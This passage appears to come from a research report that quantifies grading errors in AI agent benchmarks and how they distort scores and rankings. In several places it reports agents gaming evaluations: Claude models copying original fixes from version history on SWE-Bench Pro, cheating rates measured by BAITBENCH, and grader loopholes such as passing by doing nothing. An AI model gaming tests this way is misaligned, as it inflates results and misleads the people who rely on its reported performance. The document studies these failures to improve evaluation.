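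Added together, the two figures come to 32.5%, which matches. The DeepSWE figures add up to 1.4%, the disagreement rate that the commentary *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026) gives for that benchmark. The percentages therefore appear to be shares of all runs, and the net error on SWE-Bench Pro is their difference:

8.5 − 24.0 = −15.5 points

On this reading, the average score was 15.5 points too low. For DeepSWE, the same subtraction gives −0.8 points.

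The grader's actual error rates on correct and incorrect work must be higher than the rates reported in the press. If 8.5% of runs were false passes, agents solved at most 91.5% of runs, so the grader rejected at least 26% of correct work. By the same reasoning, it accepted at least 11% of incorrect work. For example, if agents passed 55% of their runs, they solved 70.5%, and the grader rejected 34% of correct work and accepted 29% of incorrect work.

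### Models that copied the fix

The rate varied widely between models. The judge marked more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as cheated. Typically, the agent searched the version history for the original fix and pasted it into its own patch. The judge marked none of the runs by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 as cheated, and about 1% of those by the Gemini models. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* reports that Poolside AI independently replicated the version-history finding.

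Datacurve's judge also classified 19% to 28% of the GPT-5 family's runs as false fails. Even if weak tests produced false passes for these models at the overall average rate, their scores would be about 10 to 20 points too low.

News coverage of the audit doesn't include the share of the Claude models' fails that were false, but other figures set limits on their net error. Cheated runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. If these cheated passes were 12% of all runs, Opus 4.7 passed about 67% of its runs and Opus 4.6 about 48%. If each copied fix counts as a false pass and there were no other false passes, Opus 4.7's score could be anywhere from 12 points too high, if none of its fails were false, to 21 points too low, if all of them were. For Opus 4.6, the range is from 12 points too high to 40 points too low.

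If both models had false fails at the overall rate of 24%, their scores would be about 12 points too low despite the copying. The scores would be understated by even more if judged against the task as written, because a copied fix meets that standard.

A model that copies more fixes can have a net overstated score. In Cursor's audit, about 55 points of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's 87.1% score on this benchmark came from retrieved fixes. The model failed only about 13% of its runs, so false failures could offset at most about 13 of those points. If every copied fix counts as a false pass, its score was at least 42 points too high.

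### How far to trust the audit

Datacurve had an interest in the result, because it sells coding data and the audit made a competitor's benchmark look unreliable next to its own. Shi (2026) reports in *DeepSWE*, a conference talk for the company, that the DeepSWE benchmark has since replaced SWE-Bench Pro in a coding index run by Artificial Analysis. Datacurve did publish its labels and the full records of the runs, so others can check them. The direction of its result also fits OpenAI's finding of over-strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro.

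Nobody has independently calibrated the judge. Shi says human experts took part in the review, but VentureBeat reports that a model assigned the verdicts. According to the published version of the talk, Datacurve's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between grader and judge, which is not a measured error rate.

The judge also had access to the reference solution. That could help it spot a missing requirement, but it could also make it more likely to reject a correct patch that looks different. Such a bias would hide false fails, and the true net error would be further below zero. For the net error to be zero, nearly two thirds of the runs the judge classed as false fails would have to be true fails. The same judge found very few false fails on DeepSWE, which is some evidence that it doesn't generally classify incorrect patches as correct, but it might still do so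 where the task description is vague.

The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. A test that requires a particular function name can fail every agent that does the task another way, so the 30 runs on one task are far from independent. Eight badly written tests could account for all the false fails. The 95% confidence interval for the net error would be about −19 to −12 points if the 900 runs were independent, and about −35 to +4 if all the runs on a task shared the same error. The true uncertainty is between these two, so the score was probably too low on average, but the 15.5-point estimate is far less precise than it looks.

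### Outside checks of DeepSWE

DeepSWE wrote each task and its tests from scratch, and designed the tests to check behaviour without requiring particular private functions. Before finalizing a task, DeepSWE also ran agents on it, used a language model to flag likely grading mistakes, and had a person fix them. This review should improve the tests, but it may also explain some of the agreement between DeepSWE's graders and a model judge, because a model had already been used to find disagreements.

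In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) applied each task's reference solution and ran the tests. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a software plugin. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software since the benchmark's release. If all four tasks were unsolvable, they would lower an agent's score by at most about 3.5 points.

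Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept incomplete solutions. They took each reference solution, removed one block of changes at a time, and ran the tests. They left out seven tasks where the complete solution failed or gave inconsistent results. In 36 of the remaining 106 tasks, the tests gave full marks to at least one incomplete patch. They still call DeepSWE's graders the strongest they examined.

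Weak tests in a third of the tasks can coexist with a false-pass share of 0.3%, because a gap in the tests raises an agent's score only if the agent leaves out the unchecked part and gets everything else right. Some of the removed blocks may also have been inessential. When Zhang and colleagues removed single lines instead, many of the passing cases involved only comments or documentation. Still, the weak tests make the 0.3% less reassuring, because the model judge may have missed some of the same omissions as the tests.

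Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) repaired parts of the benchmark in June. The new version grades the agent's changes in a separate container, deletes later version history, fixes software dependencies and removes unreliable tests. Scores rose by an average of 0.9 points across the ten configurations that the company ran on both versions, with individual changes from −3.8 to +9.1 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The audit had found too few wrong verdicts to explain a 9-point rise, so chance or the new environment probably contributed.

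Epoch AI, a research group, takes its DeepSWE results from Datacurve's public leaderboard, so they aren't a further check on the scores. According to Epoch AI's description, the benchmark counts timeouts as failures but leaves out runs with provider or infrastructure errors. An audit of the remaining runs can't detect any bias caused by leaving those out.

### Expert labels on web agents

The largest two-sided comparison of web agents is *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and agents' reasoning to decide whether each run had achieved its goal. A second person also labelled GPT-4o's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

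The researchers compared the experts' labels with the benchmarks' own rule-based graders on 1,106 of these runs. They report precision, the share of passes that the experts accepted, and recall, the share of solved runs that the grader passed. Low precision means many undeserved passes, and low recall means that the grader rejects much correct work. Together with the agents' success rates, these figures are enough to reconstruct the number of errors:

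| Benchmark | Runs | Precision | Recall | False passes | False fails | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 79.0% | 53.8% | 5.5% | 17.7% | −12.3 points |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 85.2% | 58.2% | 2.9% | 12.0% | −9.1 points |
| WorkArena | 64 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 4.7% | −4.7 points |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 83.3% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 9.2% | −8.0 points |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 6.5% | −3.7 points |
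| All | 1,106 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 2.9% | 11.8% | −8.9 points |

(The last three columns are calculated from the published rates. False passes and false fails are shares of all runs.)

The graders passed about 18% of the runs, while the experts judged that the agents had solved about 27%. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The expected answer was "Acadia National Park", and the grader would reject a full sentence that gave the same answer.

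Every model's overall score was too low. GPT-4o scored 16.3%, but the experts found that it solved 31.3% of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.4% and solved 33.0%. The gaps for Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.8 points. On AssistantBench, those two models' scores were too high. Qwen2.5-VL scored 2.2% there, although the experts found that it solved no tasks. This is possible because the benchmark gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

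WebArena's grading rules can pass wrong answers or fail right ones. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent, 176 WebArena tasks accept any answer that includes the required text, and 45 demand an exact match. Although more tasks use the looser rule, the experts found about three times as many false fails as false passes. Their false-pass share of 5.5% is close to the top of the range that Zhu and colleagues had estimated for WebArena, 1.4 to 5.2 points. An audit that looked only for false passes would therefore have found real errors but suggested that scores were overstated, when on net they were understated.

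The main objection is that the experts' labels may be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) rechecked 30 of the clearer runs that the experts had marked as successes and disagreed with 8 of those labels. In one of the 8 runs, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

If the experts were wrong about 8 in every 30 runs they marked as successes, the agents solved about 20% of all runs, and the overall net error shrinks from −8.9 to about −2 points. Because the sample was small, the net error could be anywhere from −5 to +3 points. The recheck covered only runs marked as successes, so it couldn't find solved runs that the experts had marked as failures.

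Dong and colleagues also sampled failed runs from the same collection. They found that 21.7% of the WebArena failures and 13.0% of the VisualWebArena failures had completed the task correctly, close to the 24.0% and 14.9% implied by the experts' labels. This supports the experts' count of false fails, so WebArena's score was probably too low, although 12 points may be too large a correction.

Later work on WebArena doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review every failed run on a smaller version of the benchmark, but none of the passes. It changed a failure to a success only when the evidence was clear. WebArena Verified has replaced the old matching rules, so the figures in the table don't apply to it.

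### When a model does the grading

A different grader can reverse the direction of the error on the same runs. Lù and colleagues also tested language models as judges. One judge based on GPT-4o had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, which works out to 9.6% false passes and 4.5% false fails. Its scores were about 5 points too high, while the rule-based graders' scores were about 9 points too low. In one run, an agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge accepted this as a purchase.

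Errors in the two directions can also nearly cancel. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, had people label every run by six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each task, and a third resolved disagreements. The researchers also built a judge model whose verdicts matched these labels about 85% of the time. The success rates it produced differed from the human ones by an average of only 3.8 points. For an agent with exactly those figures, about 9.4% of the verdicts would be wrong in one direction and 5.6% in the other. Such a judge is reasonable for estimating an agent's overall score but much less useful for deciding which runs succeeded.

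Xue and colleagues also argue that scores on WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, are badly inflated. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, while the best agent on the study's new tasks, OpenAI's Operator, reached 61%. The 29-point gap isn't a net error, because the tasks differ. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of the new ones. Much of the drop may therefore reflect harder tasks and fewer shortcuts. The judge used for WebVoyager agreed poorly with people, but this comparison can't isolate its effect on the scores.

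### Desktop tasks

Scores on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the desktop benchmark, still appear to be too low. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the benchmark's checking scripts with human evaluation on 361 tasks. They did this to test their own verifier, a model that inspects the machine after the agent has finished. They report the verifier's precision and recall against both the scripts and human evaluation.

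Those figures also reveal how many runs the people accepted. The verifier's correct passes equal its total passes times its precision, and they also equal the number of successful runs times its recall. Its total passes are the same in both comparisons, so:

successes by people / successes by scripts = (precision / recall against people) / (precision / recall against scripts)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives (94.0/95.2)/(79.2/94.4), or about 1.18. The scripts passed 55.9% of its runs, so people accepted about 66%, and the score was about 10 points too low. Using the other verifiers in the study gives almost the same answer. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent that scored 22.4%, the estimates vary more, from about 6 to 8 points too low.

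Cui and colleagues attribute the scripts' errors to false negatives, and none of these results suggests more than a few false passes. But the researchers had a reason to look for script errors, since their verifier's accuracy on the Claude runs rises from 83.1% to 92.9% when it is measured against human judgments instead of the scripts.

Two other projects found the same fault when they reviewed disagreements between a model and the scripts. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) examined 35 cases in which its judge had apparently picked a failed run over a successful one, and blamed the scripts for 23. *VeriCUA* (2026) attributes about 18 of its verifier's 28 apparent false passes on OSWorld to scripts wrongly failing the run. Because both reviews started from disagreements, they are evidence of the error's direction but can't measure its size.

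### Testing graders with prepared answers

Researchers can also test a grader by giving it answers they already know to be right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this for several benchmarks besides DeepSWE. On τ²-bench, they made wrong attempts by removing a step from the correct sequence of actions or slightly changing a value. They also made attempts the grader should accept by adding harmless steps, such as an extra look-up.

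Of the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks, 89 judged every attempt correctly. Another 33 rejected an agent that took no action, but each accepted at least one of the near misses, and on average they caught only 53% of the near misses. In the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline set, doing nothing leaves the database in the expected state. The graders gave full marks for doing nothing on 23 of these tasks, so the loophole in the original τ-bench remains in its successor. No grader rejected a correct attempt.

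Auditors tried 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only 33 worked properly in their environment. They damaged the reference solutions in standard ways, such as multiplying a number by 1.1 or cutting the end off a file. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions, but 34 of those still met the task's requirements when checked by hand. The other 10, which came from 6 tasks, were wrong. If every version that the tests rejected was also wrong, the tests accepted about 10% of the wrong versions.

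The errors were more mixed on MCP-Atlas, where one language model grades 500 tasks that involve outside tools. The model's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed 100 tasks when the numbers were 4% off and passed 40 when they were 6% off. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases and gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 tasks.

Across the benchmarks they audited, Zhang and colleagues found more graders that were too lenient than too strict. Their method makes that result more likely, because a program can easily damage a correct solution but can't easily generate the unexpected correct solutions that over-strict tests reject. Adding an extra look-up, for example, doesn't test whether a grader accepts a substantially different approach.

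Testing a grader on prepared answers can also estimate both conditional error rates. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its grader accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs (0.38%) and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones (1.50%). At those rates, the errors cancel out for an agent that solves about 20% of its tasks. When people judged 200 of the cases, both rates were 2.0%, so the errors would cancel out for an agent that solves 50%. The net error would raise or lower a score by at most 2 percentage points if agents' real mistakes resemble the prepared ones.

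### Correcting a score

If the conditional rates f and m are known, the formula given earlier recovers the solve rate s from the pass rate:

s = (pass rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

Suppose an agent passes 70% of its runs, and the grader passes 10% of unsolved runs and fails 20% of solved ones. The solve rate is 0.60/0.70, or 85.7%. If one of the error rates is off by 5 points, the corrected score changes as follows:

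| f | m | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 85.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 86.7% |
| 15% | 20% | 84.6% |
| 10% | 15% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 25% | 92.3% |

An error in f barely changes the result here, but an error in m moves it by about 6 points. In general, a small error in f changes the corrected score by (1 − s)/(1 − f − m) times as much, and a small error in m by s/(1 − f − m) times as much. It's therefore more important to know how often the grader rejects correct work when the agent is strong, and how often it passes incorrect work when the agent is weak.

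Correcting the pass rate also multiplies its chance variation by 1/(1 − f − m). For the WebArena grader that Lù and colleagues studied, this factor is 2.2, so an uncertainty of 5 points in the pass rate becomes 11 points in the corrected score.

The formula assumes that the rates apply to the agent in question, and the WebArena results show how badly this can fail. Across all four models, f was 8.9% and m was 46.2%. Applying those rates to each model gives:

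| Model on WebArena | Reported score | Corrected score | Experts' solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 48.7% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 37.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 45.9% | 33.3% |

The correction brings the first three models' scores much closer to the experts' figures, but it moves Qwen2.5-VL's score from 4 points too low to nearly 13 points too high.

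Sometimes a corrected score shows that the error rates don't fit the model. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% on SWE-Bench Pro. Correcting that score with VentureBeat's 8.5% and 24%, treated as conditional rates, gives 110%. The higher rates that the audit implies raise it even further above 100%. Error rates averaged over ten configurations and 30 tasks evidently don't describe that model on the full benchmark.

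### Estimates by benchmark

Audits that check both passes and failures give the best available estimates of the net error. Unless the table names another standard, they judge a run by whether it achieved the task's goal.

| Benchmark | Estimated net error | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | About −15.5 points on average, with large differences between models | Low to moderate. An uncalibrated model judged runs on 30 tasks for a competitor. |
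| DeepSWE | About −0.8 points | Low. The benchmark's makers used the same judge, and an outside check found weak tests. |
| SWE-bench Verified | About +16 to +24 points by the maintainers' standard | Moderate. Maintainers reviewed 296 patches, but only 31 failed ones. |
| WebArena, original graders | About −12 points | Moderate. Experts labelled all 310 runs, but a recheck disputes some labels and the models are old. |
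| VisualWebArena | About −9 points | Moderate, with the same limits. |
| WorkArena++ | About −8 points | Moderate, with the same limits. |
| WorkArena | About −5 points | Low. The sample has 64 runs and only 3 errors. |
| AssistantBench | About −4 points | Low. Experts found only 8 solved runs. |
| OSWorld-Verified | About −10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −6 to −8 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Moderate. People checked the results, but for a team whose verifier benefited from script errors. |
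| τ²-bench | Unknown | Prepared answers exposed lenient graders but give no error rate for real runs. |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Unknown | Researchers tested damaged solutions on half of the tasks they tried, and few alternative correct ones. |

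## Whether errors cancel when two agents are compared

People usually read one benchmark score next to another, to choose between models or to see whether a new agent improves on an old one. What matters then is the lead, the first agent's score minus the second's. Errors have two chances to cancel here. False passes can offset false fails within one agent's score, and whatever net error remains in each score can disappear when one is subtracted from the other:

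error in the lead = first agent's net error − second agent's net error

If two agents' scores are both 6 points too low, one agent's lead over the other is still correct. If one score is 4 points too high and the other 4 points too low, the average net error is zero, but the lead is wrong by 8 points. An average net error, such as the −15.5 points for SWE-Bench Pro, therefore doesn't show how accurate the leads on that benchmark are.

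### What a shared grader does to a lead

Suppose that f, the share of unsolved runs that pass, and m, the share of solved runs that fail, are the same for both agents. Subtracting one score from the other then gives:

lead in scores = (1 − f − m) × lead in solve rates

The benchmark ranks the agents correctly as long as f and m add up to less than 1, but it understates the lead. If f is 10% and m is 20%, agents that solve 70% and 60% of their tasks score 59% and 52%, so a 10-point lead shrinks to 7. Unsolvable tasks also shrink the lead. If 20% of tasks are unsolvable and neither agent passes any of them, a 10-point lead on the other tasks becomes 8 points on the whole benchmark.

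Apart from chance, such a grader can misrank the agents only if f or m differs between them. If the weaker agent in the example is better at finding shortcuts and passes 30% of the tasks it doesn't solve, it scores 60%, above the stronger agent's 59%.

When a grader is wrong very often, a slight difference between agents is enough. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes such a case on the retail tasks of τ-bench. τ-bench's grader replays the correct actions in the same customer database that the agent used, and it doesn't undo them afterward. Chen's own harness graded each run a second time after the session had ended. By then the database held the grader's correct result instead of the agent's, so almost any run could pass the database check. Chen replayed the saved actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database to correct the scores:

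| Agent | Recorded score | Corrected score | Share of unsolved runs that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the other two, treating the corrected score as the solve rate.)

If f had been about 93% for both agents, Qwen3.7-Plus's lead of almost 9 points over DeepSeek would have shrunk to 0.6. DeepSeek's f was slightly higher, which was enough to put it ahead. Its recorded lead of 0.3 points was well within chance variation, so the recorded scores didn't show which agent was best, but they did hide the fact that one of the top three was clearly worse than the other two. The fault was in Chen's harness, so it doesn't affect τ-bench's published scores. The corrected scores still depend on the benchmark's loose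 matching of the agent's replies.

Errors in an answer key are less harmful to comparisons between agents, because every agent faces the same key. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on program efficiency, has tasks where a wrong label is wrong for every model. In simulations with 15% of the labels corrupted, treating the errors as independent for each model overstated the uncertainty in one model's lead over another by a factor of two to three. This doesn't apply to errors that depend on what an agent did, as can happen when an agent copies a fix or writes a correct patch with an unexpected function name.

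### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on 300 web tasks

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, studied leads directly. They took the saved runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on 300 shared tasks from *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. They also had three language models judge the runs. Each judge answered two versions of the question: whether the agent had probably succeeded, and whether the record of the run supported success. The results for one judge, Astra, are shown with the experts' and the graders':

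| Basis for the verdicts | Claude | Qwen | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33.0% | 22.3% | 10.7 points |
| The benchmarks' own graders | 20.3% | 19.7% | 0.7 points |
| Astra, probable success | 26.7% | 18.3% | 8.3 points |
| Astra, supported success | 14.5% | 13.2% | 1.3 points |
| Astra, supported success, each score corrected separately | 25.7% | 18.1% | 7.6 points |

(Some of these rates follow from the published leads and errors.)

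By the experts' standard, the graders scored Claude about 13 points too low and Qwen about 3 points too low. These errors hardly cancelled, and the official scores made the two agents look about equally good. Even if the experts wrongly accepted as many runs as the recheck of their labels suggested, in the same proportion for both agents, Claude would still lead by about 8 points.

The study's main example treats the graders' verdicts as the truth and measures Astra's scores against them. With the stricter question, Astra's score was 5.83 points too low for Claude and 6.50 points too low for Qwen. These errors nearly cancelled, so the lead was wrong by only 0.67 points. Wang and colleagues then estimated the judge's error rates for each agent on a separate set of labelled tasks and used them to correct each score. After the correction, Claude's score was 5.37 points too high and Qwen's was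 1.52 points too low. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the error in the lead grew from 0.67 to 6.89 points.

So making two scores more accurate can make their difference less accurate. In some settings, though, corrections improved both the scores and the lead. The uncorrected lead was a poor measure of which agent did more of the work. The experts put the lead at 10.7 points. The corrected lead is about 3 points below that, and the uncorrected lead is more than 9 points below it.

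The choice of question also strongly affected the lead. Asking whether success was supported, rather than probable, cut Claude's lead from 8.3 to 1.3 points. When Astra could also answer that the record was inconclusive, it did so for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's, so requiring proof lowered Claude's score more. With the other judges, or with more screenshots, the lead shrank by only 1 to 4 points.

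One shopping task shows how a judge can miss a difference between two agents. The task was to select the product in the second row and second column of a grid. Claude did so, but Qwen chose the second product in the first row. When asked about probable success, the judge, Astra, passed both agents, which was a false pass for Qwen. When asked about supported success, it failed both, which was a false fail for Claude. After the researchers added saved information about each product's position, Astra passed only Claude under both questions.

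### Labelling both agents on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues recommend estimating one agent's lead over the other directly, instead of correcting each agent's score and then subtracting. Researchers draw a random sample of tasks, and people label both agents' runs on each task. The average difference between the two agents' labels is the estimate of the lead.

A small sample may happen to contain too many tasks that suit one agent. The model judge can help to detect this, because it is cheap enough to run on every task:

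estimated lead = L + b(J − j)

L is the lead on the sampled tasks according to people, j is the lead on the same tasks according to the judge, and J is the lead on all tasks according to the judge. A regression on the sampled tasks gives the weight b by measuring how closely people's verdicts on the difference between the agents follow the judge's.

Suppose people grade a sample of 50 tasks and find that the first agent leads by 16 points. The judge gives it a lead of 14 points on those tasks but only 8 on the full set, which suggests that the sample favours the first agent. If b is 0.5, the estimated lead is 16 + 0.5(8 − 14), or 13 points. This can still work if the judge is biased. If it overstated the first agent's lead by 5 points on both the sample and the full set, J and j would both rise by 5 and the estimate would stay the same.

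The researchers tested the method by repeatedly drawing 50 of the 300 tasks and comparing the estimates with the experts' lead on the full set. Across ten combinations of judge, question and evidence, the adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 16.9% to 36.9% compared with using the 50 pairs of labels alone. Labelling another 8 to 22 pairs would have reduced it by about as much.

With the adjustment, the 95% confidence interval showed Claude ahead in about 48% to 62% of samples, compared with 41% without it. Even with a true lead of more than 10 points, 100 labelled runs and a judge's verdicts on all 600, the method often failed to identify the better agent. Most leads near the top of a leaderboard are much smaller and would need far more labels. The result also depends on the standard used for labelling. If the labels were the benchmarks' own verdicts, the method would be estimating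 a lead of 0.7 points.

### Regrading saved τ²-bench runs

Regrading saved runs isolates the grader's effect on one agent's lead over another, because the agents' work stays the same. Liu regraded saved τ²-bench runs with several releases of the benchmark's software.

Release 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older runs, 77 verdicts flipped, some from pass to fail and some from fail to pass. Many of these changes offset each other within a model's score, but the extent varied by model. Scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, so the relative scores of the models at those two extremes shifted by 9.5 points. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. The release notes listed the task fixes but included no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable.

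A later fix to the grading of banking tasks raised scores, and Liu found no pass that became a fail. But some agents gained more than others, which changed the rankings. Of the 136 pairs among the leaderboard's 17 entries, 4 reversed order, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

These regrades measure how much two versions of a grader disagree. They don't measure either version's net error, because nobody checked all the verdicts against the agents' work. If the new versions are more accurate, though, the changes show how far off the old leads were.

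Regrading can also introduce errors. For four files of telecom runs, the regrading software didn't recognise the type of agent that produced them, and it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The program gave warnings about individual calls but still printed an ordinary-looking score. A similar file with a recognised agent name kept its original score.

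Some benchmarks now show when their grader has changed. τ²-bench lists results from versions 1.x and 2.0 on separate leaderboard tabs. Terminal-Bench uses three-part version numbers. A change in the first part means agents must be rerun, a change in the second means saved runs must be regraded, and a change in the third means old results are still valid.

### Do flawed benchmarks still rank agents correctly?

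A common defence of flawed benchmarks is that they still rank agents correctly. Liu accepts a limited version of this defence, noting that none of the errors in the study changes which generation of models is stronger.

The best support for cancellation comes from the repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose maintainers fixed 28 of 89 tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* compares 19 agents on the old and new versions and finds a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual scores changed by up to 12 points. According to the release note by Terminal-Bench (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. A line fitted to the new scores against the old has a slope of 1.04, so leads grew slightly on average,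 as one would expect after removing errors that had compressed them.

A stricter test of SWE-bench Verified disturbed the order more. Yu and colleagues reported in *SWE-ABS* how their stronger tests changed the ranking of the top 30 agents, and compared this with the effect of the earlier *UTBoost* tests:

| Change to the benchmark | Agents | Average change in score | Rank correlation | Moves near the top |
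|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* tests | 30 | −0.7 points | 0.98 | Third to fifth |
| *SWE-ABS* tests | 30 | −14.6 points | 0.82 | First to fifth, second to first, third to eighth |

The *SWE-ABS* tests changed the order of the agents because they lowered some scores more than others. The top five agents had started within 2.4 points of each other, and they lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points. Even the *UTBoost* tests, which barely lowered the average, changed the positions of 24 of the 30 agents. Some of these changes could come from new tests that reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found over-strict tests on 53 tasks and rewrote them, but leaving those tasks out raises the correlation only to 0.86.

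The correlation also depends on which agents are compared. The Terminal-Bench study included agents that scored below 40%, and almost any grader can separate those from the best. The 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified averaged about 74%, 5 points below the leader. A high correlation across agents with a wide range of scores is weak evidence about how well a grader ranks two agents with similar scores.

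Studies of other kinds of benchmark also disagree about how much correcting errors changes rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in a sample from an image benchmark and found that the ranking changed little, with a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.90. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after corrections for agents that turn questions into database queries. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had closely matched the full leaderboard, so an unusual sample doesn't explain the result.

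A benchmark ranks two agents in the right order if the better agent's true lead is larger than the difference between their net errors. Nearly all the errors described in this section, though not the telecom fault, would be too small to reverse a lead of 20 points. A lead of 2 points would hold only if the errors were almost the same for both agents.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, used a simulation to test whether grading errors would change its rankings. It measured how often its model grader was wrong, then added random errors at those rates 500 times. The top two models never changed places, and only the closely scored models in third to fifth place did. But the simulation treated errors as independent, and independent errors tend to average out over many verdicts, while an error that comes from one agent's habits recurs throughout its runs.

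Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. On tasks with planted shortcuts, *BAITBENCH* found cheating rates ranging from 20.8% of runs for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs produced no experiments, and among the rest it was 46.8%. Datacurve found a similar difference between Claude and GPT models on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor reran its tests without copying, the score difference between Claude Opus 4.8 Max and two GPT models changed by about 13 points.

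An agent that cheats less can also look worse than its predecessor. Luo and colleagues compared Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Fable 5 had passed. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of them, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 that Fable 5.1 failed. Counting only tasks without a confirmed violation, Fable 5 passed 13 and Fable 5.1 passed 32. This count somewhat overstates Fable 5.1's lead, because it excludes a task if any attempt included a violation, and Fable 5 might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The two models also didn't run under identical conditions. But the original 13-task advantage isn't evidence that Fable 5 is the better programmer.

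Leaked test questions can have the same effect outside agent benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Without credit for leaked questions, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5 points.

Differences in working style can distort a comparison as much as cheating can. Exact text matching, for example, penalises an agent that answers in full sentences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in code. For one task, a correct patch also updates an example settings file used by the tests. The old grader failed the run because it couldn't apply its own changes to the file the agent had edited. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 together failed 44 runs because of conflicts of this kind. An agent that left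 such files alone would have avoided these failures, even if its code was no better.

The way an agent finishes also affects whether errors cancel. Grading the skipped conversations closed HAL's 13-point gap between two scaffolds. It also reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among 27 sets of runs, a much larger share than the banking fix reversed.

A time limit can create a similar gap between agents that work at different speeds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that most of the gap closed when agents had up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Running out of time is a fair failure if the benchmark is meant to measure speed, but most of Codex's lead is an error if the benchmark is meant to measure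 whether an agent can do the task at all.

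## Whether the balance shifts as models grow stronger

Errors can distort a new model's lead over an old one on the same benchmark, just as they can distort any other lead. The two models may differ a lot in ability, and even a grader with fixed error rates affects the scores of weak and strong agents differently.

### If the grader's error rates stay the same

The net error is (1 − s)f − sm, where s is the solve rate, f is again the share of unsolved runs that pass, and m is the share of solved runs that fail. It changes from positive to negative when s rises above f/(f + m). If f and m are both 10%, the sign changes at a solve rate of 50%. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks gains 8 points on the tasks it didn't solve, loses 2 on the ones it did, and scores 26%. An agent that solves 80% gains 2 points, loses 8, and scores 74%. The two agents' solve rates differ by 60 points, but their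 scores differ by only 48.

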